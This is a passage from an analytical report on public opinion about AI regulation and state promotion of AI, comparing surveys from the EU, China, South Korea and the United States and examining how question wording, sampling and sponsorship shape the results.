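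Respondents also did not have to choose between investment and rules. Their answers show that they accept this kind of promotion, as Europeans do, but not that they would give up safety rules to get it. The other questions, about excitement over AI and hopes for the economy, are less relevant because they measure expectations. A person can have those expectations and still think that companies should operate without public money.

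Fewer people accept the other half of the argument, that restraint is already costing them money. Ipsos asked people to choose between the statement that their country's economy can benefit from AI and the statement that their country is putting limits on AI that will prevent this. Only 36% chose the second. The share was highest in South Africa, at 49%, and was 21% in South Korea and 16% in the UAE. The two statements are not mutually exclusive, so some people who chose the first may also think the limits are too tight. The South Korean respondents also answered before their country's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026.

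Google sells AI products and paid for the survey, so it has an interest in how people read the results. In *From experimental to essential* (2026), it writes that "the public continues to support AI innovation", which is a fair account of the 58%. Other parts of its summary are less careful. It says that 69% want governments and technology companies to work together on access to public services, but Ipsos asked only about governments using AI and did not mention companies. It also says that 74% have confidence in technology companies to oversee AI, but more than half of those people had only "some confidence", and 35% of all respondents had a lot or total confidence. This doesn't make the country figures wrong, but they are safer to use with the original question wording beside them.

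### Optimists who want rules

If hope about AI led people to reject regulation, the effect should be easy to see in China. In April 2024, Corvino and Li surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, the country's two most prestigious universities. They recruited the students through online forums open only to current students and paid each a small sum. Of those surveyed, 80% agreed that AI will do more good than harm for society, and 7.5% disagreed.

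Even more of them, 85.3%, agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, while 6% disagreed and the rest were neutral or unsure. (The article's summary misprints the 85.3% as 31%.) If 80% agreed with one statement and 85% with the other, at least 65% agreed with both. Acquiescence bias may have slightly raised agreement with both statements.

The students were less willing to stop AI than to regulate it. More of them opposed (43%) than supported (35%) a worldwide pause of at least six months in developing large-scale systems. The pattern was similar in a survey by the Center for Long-Term AI, a Beijing research organisation. Corvino and Li report that 91% of its Chinese respondents supported a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance for every large AI model used in social services, but only 27% supported a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.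 Respondents apparently saw rules as a condition for using AI, but thought a pause would mean going without it.

People can be optimistic about AI and still want it regulated. A patient who hopes that AI will find tumours early also wants somebody to check that the software works. And the more a person expects AI to change their life, the more they have to lose if it goes wrong. Corvino and Li note that optimists in other countries have typically been keener to minimise regulation, but the Chinese case shows that an optimistic public does not necessarily want light rules. Lundgren and Tallberg found a weak preference for safety in China and India, which does not amount to a preference for promotion.

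Some of the students may have been thinking of state guidance and support as well as strict rules, as may some of the people who answered Lundgren and Tallberg's question on whether AI requires regulation. Corvino and Li describe a government that began regulating AI in 2021 and has also given resources to the leading laboratories. The Center for Long-Term AI described the rules as mandatory in its question, so it is clearer what people were accepting.

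### Guarded answers and online samples

Chinese students may also have had reasons to agree with their government. The survey was anonymous, but they had to give an identifier from WeChat, the messaging app, to be paid. Corvino and Li warn that fear of the authorities can lead people to give the acceptable answer, and they note that the question on regulation was one of two with political implications. Hope about AI also matches official policy, so caution could have inflated both results.

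Some of the other answers suggest that it did not determine every response. When the students ranked the risks of AI, they most often put surveillance or loss of privacy first, a sensitive answer in a country with so many state cameras. A third also supported a pause in AI, which their leaders consider vital. The more serious problem is that the respondents were students at two elite universities in Beijing, and Corvino and Li say that the results do not extend to the rest of the country.

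The 82% support for a government investment programme in the UAE is similarly hard to take at face value, because publicly criticising the government is risky there. Ipsos also sampled residents, most of whom are foreigners, so the figure doesn't specifically measure the views of citizens.

The main weakness of the surveys in poorer countries is that they sample people online. In the survey for Google, 88% of Nigerians and 86% of Indians said they had used an AI tool in the past year, compared with 54% of Americans. The Nigerian and Indian figures are implausibly high for all adults. Stanford HAI notes a similar contrast in a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which employees in India, Nigeria and China reported more use of AI at work than Europeans did. In data on whole populations, however, AI adoption is higher in richer countries. The Nigerians in the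 Melbourne survey were disproportionately urban and well educated. The researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they adjusted for age and education, which is reassuring, but no adjustment can recover the views of people an online survey doesn't reach.

People who use AI like it more, so an online survey that over-represents them overstates public enthusiasm. Google reports that 69% of users in its survey were more excited than concerned, compared with 29% of non-users. Suppose these rates hold in a country where a third of adults use AI, but two-thirds of the online sample do. The survey would put the share who are more excited than concerned at about 56%, when the true figure is about 42%. Support for public investment is probably overstated too, because it closely tracks excitement across countries.

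Both problems are much smaller in South Korea, where nearly all adults are online and people can criticise the government openly. The 82% support for public investment there is therefore better evidence for the case than Nigeria's slightly higher figure. But Koreans want rules as well as promotion. SNU AIHC's *Public Perception Survey*, which Seoul National University researchers run with MIT AgeLab, questioned 1,000 South Korean adults in each of 2021, 2023 and 2025. Willingness to use AI rose over those years, most of all in finance, but perceived risk and support for regulation rose too.

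## The case that citizens want rules and promotion together

The South Korean trend fits a third reading of the evidence, in which most people see no conflict between binding rules and government support for AI, and want companies to keep developing it while the state pays for some of the work and sets the conditions. Governments already treat medicines this way. They fund research behind new drugs and forbid companies to sell a drug that has not passed its trials, and few patients consider this requirement hostile to medicine.

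People who hold this view often add that rules help a technology spread, because buyers hesitate over products that nobody has checked. AlgoSoc notes that the EU and Canada used to defend AI legislation partly on these grounds. Canada's government said a thriving data economy needed a legal framework that citizens could trust. Support for local companies may also make rules easier to enforce, because a government has more power over a company at home than over one abroad.

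If citizens want both rules and promotion, a single scale from "strict" to "supportive" measures opinion poorly. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) describes people's preferences as part of "multidimensional belief systems" and points out that some people support legal limits in principle but find the current ones excessive. The Social Science Research Council's *The Ipsos AI Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness about AI are now almost equally common across 32 countries, and that increasingly the same people feel both.

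### The Special Eurobarometer of 2026

The best evidence for this reading comes from the EU. The European Commission runs regular opinion surveys called Eurobarometers, including "special" ones that cover a single subject in depth. A special Eurobarometer conducted in February and March 2026 covered the Digital Decade, the EU's programme of digital targets for 2030.

The survey included two opposing statements about AI, quoted in The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* (2026). Of the respondents, 80% said AI development "should be carefully regulated to ensure safety", even if this meant "some constraints" on developers, and 15% said it "should be allowed with as few restrictions as possible", even at some risk to safety. The shares add up to 95%, so this was probably one forced-choice question with about 5% undecided. If so, acquiescence bias had little effect on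 the result.

Each statement mentions a drawback, which makes the question fairer than many. But "carefully" is a flattering word, and "some constraints" on developers is a small drawback that does not fall on respondents. The 80% is higher than the 55 to 73% who put regulation first in YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence?*, where the drawback was slower development. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* (2026) describes the 15% as favouring development "without restrictions", but someone who wants as few restrictions as possible may still accept several.

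The same survey had several questions about European technology, most of which did not mention a drawback. The table paraphrases the positions.

| Position | Drawback mentioned | Share of EU respondents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI development carefully | Some constraints on AI developers | 80 |
| Prioritise investment in digital services developed and controlled in Europe | None | 85 |
| Reduce dependence on digital technology from outside the EU | None | 82 |
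| Prioritise helping EU companies develop European-owned AI tools | None | 74 |
| Would personally switch to an EU-based digital provider | Slightly higher costs | 58 |

The 85% is the least relevant figure because the question covered digital services in general. Womandigital's *Digital Decade 2026* gives the wording as services "developed and controlled in Europe", which would include cloud storage. The 74% is the better measure of support for promoting AI.

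Even the 74% figure combines two wishes, because the tools were to be European-owned. Some respondents may want more AI, while others mainly want less of it to come from the United States and China. People's reasons for switching to an EU provider suggest that the second group is large. CDE Almería's *The report "State of the Digital Decade 2026" highlights progress* (2026) lists the five main ones: security and reliability (50%), protection of personal data (49%), clearer rules and consumer protection (39%), less dependence on other countries (33%), and support for the EU's economy and competitiveness (30%). The economic reason, which is central to the case for promotion, ranked last of the five. People also expect the top three from regulation, so many Europeans may prefer EU providers because they want protection.

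The Brussels Times reports that 66% of Belgian respondents wanted the EU and its member states to speed up the development and take-up of AI when the question did not mention who would own it. This is a clear majority, though smaller than the 74% of Belgians who wanted help for European-owned tools.

The wish for European technology may have grown since the survey. *Europeans want less dependence on foreign technologies, study finds* (Trindade Pereira, 2026) reports that the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models in June 2026. That gave Europeans a concrete example of the risks of dependence. In October, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Mehrheit der Europäer:innen befürwortet digitale Alternativen aus Europa* (2026) reported 67% support for European alternatives, including AI applications. This figure is lower than the earlier survey's, but the question was different,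 so it does not mean that support has fallen.

### How many people hold both views

The Eurobarometer figures do not directly show how many people want both careful regulation and help for European AI companies. They do set a minimum. Out of every 100 respondents, 80 chose careful regulation and 20 did not. Suppose all 20 of the others were among the 74 who wanted help for AI companies. That would still leave 54 who wanted both:

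minimum overlap = 80 + 74 − 100 = 54%

At most 74% of respondents could have wanted both careful regulation and help for AI companies, and only if everyone who wanted help also wanted regulation. If the two answers were unrelated, about 59% (0.80 × 0.74) would have given both. The overlap must be at least 54% (80% + 74% − 100%), so a majority gave both answers however the two were related.

The same calculation applies to hopes and fears about AI. *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, from data.europa.eu, cites an earlier Eurobarometer in which more than 70% of Europeans agreed that AI and robots improve productivity at work, and 66% agreed that AI could destroy more jobs than it creates. At least 36% must have agreed with both.

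The minimum of 54% holds only if both percentages describe the same population. If the 74% left out people with no opinion, and they made up a tenth of the sample, the share of all respondents would be about 67% and the minimum would fall to 47%. The calculation also fails if the two surveys covered different countries, or if opinion changed between them. Each extra condition also lowers the minimum. The share who wanted careful regulation, help for AI companies *and* investment in European digital services could be as low as 80 + 74 + 85 − 200 = 39%.

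More seriously, people's answers may not reflect firm views. Respondents seem to have judged the question about AI companies on its own, so some may have agreed with it out of habit. If that added 10 points, true support would be 64% and the minimum overlap 44%. An error of just over 4 points would bring the minimum overlap below half. The actual overlap could still exceed half, and the Commission could check by counting the respondents who gave both answers.

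### Rules for high-risk systems

The AlgoSoc survey asked people in six countries, four of them outside the EU, what kind of AI regulation they want. In April 2025, as part of a study of AI and journalism, researchers questioned 6,961 people aged 18 to 70 online in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Each country's sample matched its population by age, gender, education and region.

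Respondents rated their agreement with six statements. In all six countries, they opposed letting technology companies develop AI without government restrictions and wanted the government to decide when AI is safe. They also agreed that only high-risk AI systems should be regulated. These three answers are consistent if people want the government to classify AI systems by risk, regulate the high-risk ones and leave the rest alone, which is roughly how the EU's AI Act works.

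Acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with survey statements, cannot explain why people rejected unrestricted development, because they did so by disagreeing with a statement. The bias may have inflated agreement that only high-risk systems need rules. That statement is also hard to interpret without examples, because a respondent who counts chatbots as high-risk wants far more regulation than one who is thinking only of autonomous weapons, though both would agree with it.

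Another question asked people to choose the three aspects of life that AI regulation should protect most. Human rights came first in every country. Economic well-being came next in four countries, while the Danes and the Dutch chose national security more often. Technological innovation was also a fairly common choice in many countries, especially Japan, South Africa and the US. The people who chose it evidently think regulation can protect innovation, so a poll that presents the two as opposites would misrepresent their views.

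Respondents' rejection of unrestricted development supports AlgoSoc's conclusion that citizens have little enthusiasm for deregulation, but their preference for regulating only high-risk systems is compatible with removing some rules from safer products. The researchers also write that citizens are increasingly frustrated at being "powerless spectators", but a single survey cannot show an increase because it measures opinion only once. They acknowledge that many respondents were ambivalent about how to regulate AI. None of the questions they describe concerned subsidies or other state support, so the survey is evidence of support for limited rules but provides little evidence about attitudes to promotion.

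### Rules rather than bans

A larger survey suggests that people want to keep using AI while governments regulate it. The research company Mandate polled nearly 14,000 people in the US, the UK and seven other European countries, and Tibor Dessewffy summarised the results in the online magazine Social Europe in September 2026. He concludes that people use AI, see its benefits and want rules and protection, and that a total ban would soon lose support because it would clash with everyday life. He advises European progressives to "embrace the technology, protect workers, and write the rules".

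The figures on use support part of this. In Spain, 65% of respondents use an AI chatbot every week, compared with 47% in the US and 37% in the UK. Few people who use a product weekly are likely to want it banned, although some may feel they have to use it for work. But Dessewffy's article gives no percentages for views on regulation or a ban, so it is weaker evidence on those points than the Eurobarometer.

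The poll also shows that support for "rules rather than bans" can mean different things in different countries. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in the other European countries. Dessewffy argues that Americans and Britons want to restrain a technology they already consider harmful, while other Europeans want safeguards around one they have yet to judge. In Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary, between 41% and 45% were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know.

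The case that citizens want both rules and promotion is therefore probably stronger in continental Europe than in the US, where about two-thirds of voters want AI development to slow down. But support for both may also be less stable in continental Europe. A person with no firm opinion of AI can easily agree to regulate it and fund it, and may drop one after a scandal or a wave of redundancies.

### When support has a price

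The main objection to this reading is that people can approve of everything when they don't have to choose. The Eurobarometer let respondents call any number of things a priority. Besides the items in the table, 92% wanted the EU to prioritise protecting children online and 89% wanted digital tools to be more accessible. A government with a limited budget cannot put everything first. On this view, the 54% shows only that people prefer two attractive proposals to none.

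Support falls when people would have to pay. Among Europeans, 85% wanted the EU to prioritise investment in European digital services, but only 58% would switch to a European provider at slightly higher cost. Support fell even in the most enthusiastic countries, from 94% to 73% in Sweden and from 92% to 76% in Denmark. Trindade Pereira reports that willingness to switch was 35% in Estonia and 45% in Bulgaria and Czechia. These questions measure different things, since a person might want public investment and still be unable to afford a more expensive service. If the same people answered the questions about regulation and switching, at least 38% of Europeans want careful regulation of AI and would also pay a little more for a European provider.

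Public support for promoting AI seems weaker when it competes with other priorities for public money. IE University's *European Tech Insights* surveyed 3,010 adults in nine EU countries and the UK in October 2025. About 71% would rather spend public funds on priorities such as education and healthcare than on AI investment to stay competitive. Asked for Europe's top technological goal, 42% chose safety and resilience, 36% inclusion and 22% competitiveness.

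The 71% and the Eurobarometer's 74% come from different populations, so the overlap formula gives only a rough estimate. If both figures held for the same people, at least 45% would want the EU to prioritise help for AI companies but would rather spend the money on something else, so by "priority" they would mean little more than "a good idea".

But schools and hospitals are unusually popular uses of public money, and many other items would also rank below them. The choice is also partly artificial, because a government that pays for software to read hospital scans is spending on both AI and healthcare. Europeans want AI development to improve public services, including healthcare and education, according to The Brussels Times. The result suggests that support for AI subsidies is shallow when their stated purpose is competitiveness, but it does not show that people oppose them.

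In the Mandate poll, 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, compared with roughly 20 to 30% in the European countries. Many Americans who support building electricity and internet capacity for AI would presumably object to having it on their own street.

### Governments that do both

Those who think the public wants both rules and promotion reply that polls distort opinion when they force people to choose, because governments rarely have to. A subsidy uses public money, while the companies bound by a safety rule pay most of its cost. Polls that set safety against a national lead in AI therefore miss any support for a policy that serves both.

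The EU already combines binding rules on AI with public funding, and it supports digital technology well beyond AI gigafactories. Under the Digital Decade, member states have committed to 1,934 measures worth €289.3 billion, of which €205.9 billion comes from public budgets, according to the European Commission's *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026). These measures cover all digital policy, not just AI. In June 2026 the Commission also proposed a law that would effectively bar non-European companies from some public contracts in sensitive fields such as defence and healthcare.

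Rules and promotion do compete in some cases, though, including the AI Act. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved changes that postpone some duties for companies with high-risk systems, exempt machinery makers from overlapping AI requirements, and narrow the definition of a safety component. The changes also ban AI "nudification" tools, which create fake nude images of real people. A Commission spokesperson called the revised rules simpler and "innovation-friendly" and said they strengthened protection. Campaigners said the changes would favour large American companies. Ava Lee of the group People vs Big Tech argued that laws like the AI Act give Europe control over its digital future, so weakening them undermines the EU's attempt to build its own technology.

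Public opinion supports some of these changes more than others. AlgoSoc found a preference for regulating only high-risk systems. Exempting products in which AI only assists the user fits that preference, but postponing duties for high-risk systems goes against it. The Eurobarometer is less useful here because it doesn't show how people who want both careful regulation and help for companies, at least 54%, would choose when the two conflict. For example, a company building a European-owned medical AI system may want more time to meet the safety rules, and the survey doesn't show whether these people would support giving it that time.

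## How far the wording of the question decides the answer

Most of the evidence for all three readings comes from polls, and the pollster decides which options people can choose. One view is that a majority would still support AI rules under any fair wording, even one that mentions a drawback. The opposing view is that pollsters create much of that majority by asking people to choose between sensible-sounding rules and an alternative that almost nobody wants. The US is the best place to test this, because organisations with opposing aims have polled American voters and published their full questionnaires.

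### Eight questions about federal oversight

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute, which favours binding safety rules, recruited respondents through volunteer online panels and puts the margin of error at 4.2 points. Eight of the questions concerned federal oversight of advanced AI. Respondents chose between two approaches in five of them, and in the other three they read an argument from each side before supporting or opposing a single proposal. The table summarises the wording in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), with results in per cent.

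| Question | Argument for the other side | For oversight | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | None | 78 | 8 | 14 |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Slower innovation, too much government control | 71 | 13 | 16 |
| Focus on safety review, or on helping US companies develop AI quickly | Staying ahead of foreign competitors | 69 | 19 | 12 |
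| Formal review before release, or light-touch oversight | Red tape, slower innovation | 68 | 20 | 12 |
| A formal safety review before release | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control | 65 | 19 | 15 |
| Required review, or voluntary review | None | 65 | 22 | 14 |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | Companies understand AI best | 62 | 24 | 14 |
| Government testing for national security risks | Government influence over companies, slower US development | 59 | 23 | 18 |

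Oversight won in all eight questions, by at least five to two. Mentioning a drawback made no consistent difference. The bill requiring safety tests had 71% support even though respondents had read that it might slow innovation, while required review had 65% with no drawback mentioned. The alternative offered mattered more. In the five forced choices, the share choosing the lighter option ranged from 8%, when it was no regulation, to 24%, when companies would set and check their own standards.

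The 78% is the most striking figure, but it is one of the least informative because the question contained no argument against the standards, whereas the institute writes that its central questions presented regulation "with the counterargument attached". Respondents read that the standards would help prevent AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control. The alternative was no additional regulation of AI producers, with users solely responsible for illegal activity. If respondents took the survey in its published order, they had already answered questions about bioweapons and losing control of AI.

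The choice between required and voluntary review is more useful because President Trump's June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary review. Voters preferred required review by 65% to 22%, so most want more than the order provides.

The lowest figure, 59%, may partly reflect who would do the testing. The question described tests that the federal government was already arranging with AI companies, and 56% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans supported them. When the proposal was a bill in Congress, 72% of each party supported it. Some Democrats probably liked the idea of testing but distrusted the Trump administration to carry it out.

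### The same ban against different alternatives

The institute also asked about temporarily banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved such systems safe. The ban won by 63% to 17% when the alternative was no regulation, but lost by 66% to 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. A campaigner for a ban could truthfully quote the 63%, and an opponent could quote the 21%. The institute interprets the 63% more as a rejection of unregulated AI than as a call for prohibition, which is reasonable given how far support for the ban fell when standards were an option.

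It then applied the same method to data centres "in your community". Voters compared three policies in pairs: banning new data centres, allowing them with no AI-specific rules, and allowing them with guardrails on the AI systems.

| Choice | First option (%) | Second option (%) | Not sure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, or allow without AI rules | 57 | 21 | 22 |
| Ban, or allow with guardrails | 38 | 47 | 15 |
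| Allow without AI rules, or allow with guardrails | 6 | 73 | 20 |

The ban was worded identically in the first two pairs, but support for it fell by 19 points when the alternative included guardrails. A newspaper could accurately report from the first pair that most voters want to keep data centres out, and from the second that more voters would let them in than keep them out. The second report would be less certain, because the 9-point lead for guardrails is barely larger than its margin of error of about 8 points.

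The institute concludes that voters most clearly oppose data centres without rules. It adds that majorities of Democrats (72%) and Republicans (76%) accept a local data centre with guardrails, but those figures come from the third pair, in which both options allowed the data centre. When a ban was an option, Democrats split evenly between the ban and guardrails, at 44% each.

It is also unclear what won people over. Some voters may have chosen help for workers, since the guardrails could include retraining and other job protections as well as safety rules. The guardrails did not cover electricity or water. *Proceed with Caution* (Whittaker, 2026) reports on a July 2026 poll for the centre-left think tank Third Way, in which 62% wanted to make data centres harder to build because they strain supplies and raise costs. A guardrail on electricity prices might have reduced support for the ban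 further.

Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*, from December 2025, found a similar gap. Respondents read an argument for building more data centres to support jobs, growth and competition with China, followed by one of two rebuttals. One called for building them in a way that protects consumers and the environment and makes technology companies pay their share. More people agreed than disagreed with it, by 44 points. The other called for slowing or stopping construction, and its margin was 4 points.

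Answers also depend on the location the question names. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 72% of Americans told Quinnipiac in late September that they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Yet most voters in the Harvard CAPS/Harris poll from the same week opposed a statewide ban. Many people seem to accept data centres in their state but not in their own community.

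### What a stated cost changes

An earlier survey of 1,228 people tests more directly how mentioning a drawback of regulation affects support. According to AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), 68% supported mandatory cybersecurity standards for AI developers in January 2025, and 9% opposed them. The next question raised the same issue with an argument from each side. The argument against was that the requirements were burdensome and would deter innovation. Support fell to 64% and opposition rose to 15%. The arguments changed few minds, although some people may have stuck to their first answer to seem consistent.

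The polling company Change Research gave voters two options, each with a stated downside. In March 2025, 62% of voters wanted strict rules "to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation", according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. Only 20% preferred fewer rules to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if that increased the risk from AI. However, the phrase "safe and fair" makes the strict rules sound attractive.

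Opponents of regulation most often warn that the US would lose its lead to China. Change Research raised this possibility with 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, and a majority still preferred stricter rules, as Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Yet in March 2025, 65% of voters thought it worthwhile to try to keep the US lead. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and the lead, and that most choose safety when they have to pick.

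One reason may be that the race with China matters less to people than other concerns do. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China, but they did not have to rank it against anything. In the Third Way poll, China overtaking the US as the dominant economic power came last among the concerns voters rated. AI as a whole is not a priority for many voters either, ranking last of 13 issues in a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). People who rarely think about a subject are also more likely to be influenced by a question's wording.

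Mentioning China changes some voters' answers. In POLITICO's *Poll* (2026), only 13% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 wanted the federal government to stay out of regulating AI. But when the question mentioned China, 42% of Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement preferred developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Another 42% preferred safe and well-regulated AI, even if China develops faster. Among Trump's other voters, 54% chose safe and well-regulated AI.

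The largest effect comes from a May 2024 survey of 2,000 registered voters, described in America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). Gingrich360, former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich's company, helped run the survey. At first, 66% wanted policies that limit AI development and 19% wanted development as quickly as possible. The pollsters then asked whether a Chinese lead was a greater danger than rapid development at home, and whether respondents trusted the Chinese Communist Party to keep to an agreement on limits. When they repeated the first question, support for limits fell to 50% and support for speed rose to 33%. Limits still led by 17 points, although the added questions raised only one side's concern.

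In all these polls, the drawbacks of rules fell on the country or on AI companies. None of the questions mentioned a higher monthly bill or a longer wait for medical treatment. Support for European technology fell sharply when Europeans considered paying slightly more for it themselves, and support for rules might fall in the same way.

### The smaller majority in the AI Index

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives much less lopsided results. In it, 41% of Americans said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. The figures come from CHIP50's *AI across America* (2025), an academic survey of nearly 21,000 people. With a sample that large, chance can explain almost none of the gap between this result and the institute's 78% to 8%.

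Most of the gap comes from the alternative each question offers. A person who thinks the federal government will regulate AI too heavily can still prefer a rule against AI-made bioweapons to no rule at all. That person would be among the 27% in one survey and the 78% in the other.

CHIP50 also asked voters to predict whether regulation would go too far or fall short. Those who wanted strict rules and expected to get them had no reason to say it would fall short. There was no "about right" option, so anyone content with what they expected had to answer "not sure" or choose one of those two answers. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people to judge what the government had already done, 65% said it had regulated AI too little.

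Even similarly worded questions can produce majorities of different sizes when the respondents and the preceding questions differ. In November 2025, the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters whether they were more worried that the government would not regulate AI enough or would regulate it too much. *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports that 68% said not enough, 21% said too much, and 11% were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 76% were more worried about too little regulation, compared with 60% in the CHIP50 survey. Likely voters follow politics more closely than other adults, which may explain why fewer were unsure. They had also just been asked whether they trust AI companies to prioritise safety and whether big technology companies have too much influence over AI policy, which probably pushed some of them towards regulation.

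Voters in the same survey gave stricter AI regulation a 47-point lead. When Demand Progress next asked them the same question about government regulation of business in general, they split almost evenly, with 45% more worried about too much regulation and 44% about too little. This is good evidence that the question's format alone does not create a majority for rules.

### Who paid for the polls

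Many of these sponsors want a particular policy. In an appeal to donors on the funding site Manifund, the AI Policy Institute describes its mission as "to channel public concern into effective governance", with much of its focus on the risk of humanity losing control of AI. The institute wrote its own questionnaire, and in 2023 it paid YouGov to repeat some of the questions with identical wording. The results were close, which is reassuring about the institute's online panels but can't show whether the wording was biased, since both polls used the same wording.

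Sponsors also choose which results to emphasise. One of the institute's charts is headed "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%". The chart leaves out the question on government-led standards, which 61% of Republicans preferred, and the one on shared international standards, which 49% supported.

Other advocates of regulation have narrowed the options. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked 750 Republican voters how the government should approach risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41% chose compulsory government approval before release, and 9% chose "neither". The question offered no option for voluntary testing or company standards. Adding the first two answers would give 91% support for strict regulation, but that total is weak evidence of how many Republicans would choose it over something milder.

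Industry polls have similar problems. TechNet, a technology trade group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, polled 1,978 registered voters on 22–24 November 2025. In its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), 71% preferred "a single national development policy" for AI to 50 states each mandating their own. The question had no "don't know" option. Respondents then considered a series of statements, mostly about how conflicting state laws would harm start-ups and the US in its race with China. When the pollsters repeated the question, 75% chose the national policy, and TechNet put that figure at the top of its findings.

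In the Demand Progress survey, conducted the same week, 52% of respondents said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws, and 35% said they should not. Both results can be accurate, because a voter may like the idea of a national policy without wanting Congress to cancel state laws, and the TechNet question did not mention cancelling them. When Demand Progress spelled out the choice, 34% wanted a single national standard that states could not add to, and 53% wanted a national minimum that states could add to.

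TechNet also changed the meaning of one result in its summary. It reports that 68% think state and local authorities should not set "security standards" for AI, but the question concerned "national security standards", which few people would want local government to set. TechNet did not ask whether AI rules should be strict or light.

The strongest evidence that sponsors don't fully determine the results comes from organisations that would have preferred a different answer. The Cicero Institute, which warns that overregulation would drive AI research and investment abroad, paid for a survey of 1,170 likely voters in February 2025. Its *2025 National Artificial Intelligence Poll* (2025) shows that 57% wanted more regulation of AI and 7% wanted less. The Gingrich-linked survey also found a majority for limits, in questions that came before any mention of China. Sponsors can still make the majority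 larger or smaller, or avoid it by asking about a different subject.

### The missing question about subsidies

Nearly all these questions set rules against fewer rules, voluntary rules or none, so they compare strict regulation only with hands-off policy. In June 2026, the institute's closest question to one about state support offered a choice between safety review and helping American companies develop AI quickly, and 19% preferred helping companies. But choosing help also meant rejecting new review requirements, and respondents were not told what the help would be or what it would cost.

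Its January 2025 survey included a rare question about subsidies, which offered two ways to keep the US ahead of China. While 25% of respondents chose "subsidies and limiting regulation" to speed up American AI, 45% preferred export controls and security requirements to slow China down, and 30% were unsure. Supporters of subsidies again had to accept less regulation, so the result doesn't show how many people would want subsidies alongside safety rules. Respondents also saw no price for either approach.

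Another question in that survey hints that state support for AI does not have much public appeal. 56% supported giving the US AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law, but only 47% supported a bill that would do this and also fund or organise research datasets, testing facilities and prize competitions for AI breakthroughs. Opposition rose by only 4 points, so most of the people the bill lost seem to have become unsure, perhaps because the longer list confused them.

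Voters are more supportive of promoting AI when they think of its benefits. In the Cicero poll, 50% wanted it to be easier for companies to develop AI that helps find cures for rare diseases, and 10% wanted it to be harder. For AI that improves national security, the figures were 34% and 17%. "Easier" could mean a research grant or a shorter safety review, so a supporter of state promotion and an opponent of all regulation could both cite the 50% as support for their view.

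There are fewer questions about public money, and the results are mixed. In the survey for Google, a narrow majority of Americans supported public investment in AI infrastructure, but the question gave no cost. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that voters are deeply sceptical of multi-billion-dollar federal AI contracts. But a contract buys something for the government, so doubts about contracts may not extend to a tax credit or a public computing centre.

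A fair question would let people choose safety rules and subsidies separately. It could offer both, either one alone, or neither, and state a downside for each policy, such as a six-month delay for new products under the rules and $50 a year in tax per household for the subsidies. If researchers showed random groups different delays and taxes, they could estimate how much delay people would accept for safety and how much tax they would pay for faster progress.

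## Which groups of citizens differ

If 65% of a country favour more rules on AI, every group may lean that way to some degree, or one large group may want fewer rules but be outnumbered. Where all groups lean the same way, a government can tighten the rules without defying any large part of the electorate. Most of the detailed comparisons come from the United States, where the obvious comparison is between supporters of different parties.

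### Party

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in the United States want more regulation of AI. In February and March 2026, 65% of adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). Among Democrats, 77% said "too little", compared with 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. In Navigator Research's October survey, 66% wanted more regulation, including 74% of Democrats, 56% of independents and 61% of Republicans. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 24 points in Annenberg's survey and 13 in Navigator's.

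Other surveys found gaps as small as 5 points. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 59% of 5,154 adults wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks, while 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 76% put safety ahead of innovation. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* asked whether people worried more about too little regulation or too much. A poll by AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, asked about the speed of AI development. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. The table shows the percentages by party.

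| Position | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants strict rather than minimal regulation | July 2026 | 62 | 57 | 5 |
| Puts safety ahead of innovation | September 2026 | 80 | 73 | 7 |
| Worries more about too little regulation than too much | August 2024 | 64 | 55 | 9 |
| Wants more regulation | October 2026 | 74 | 61 | 13 |
| Thinks AI is developing too fast | September 2026 | 76 | 54 | 22 |
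| Thinks the government has done too little to regulate AI | February–March 2026 | 77 | 53 | 24 |

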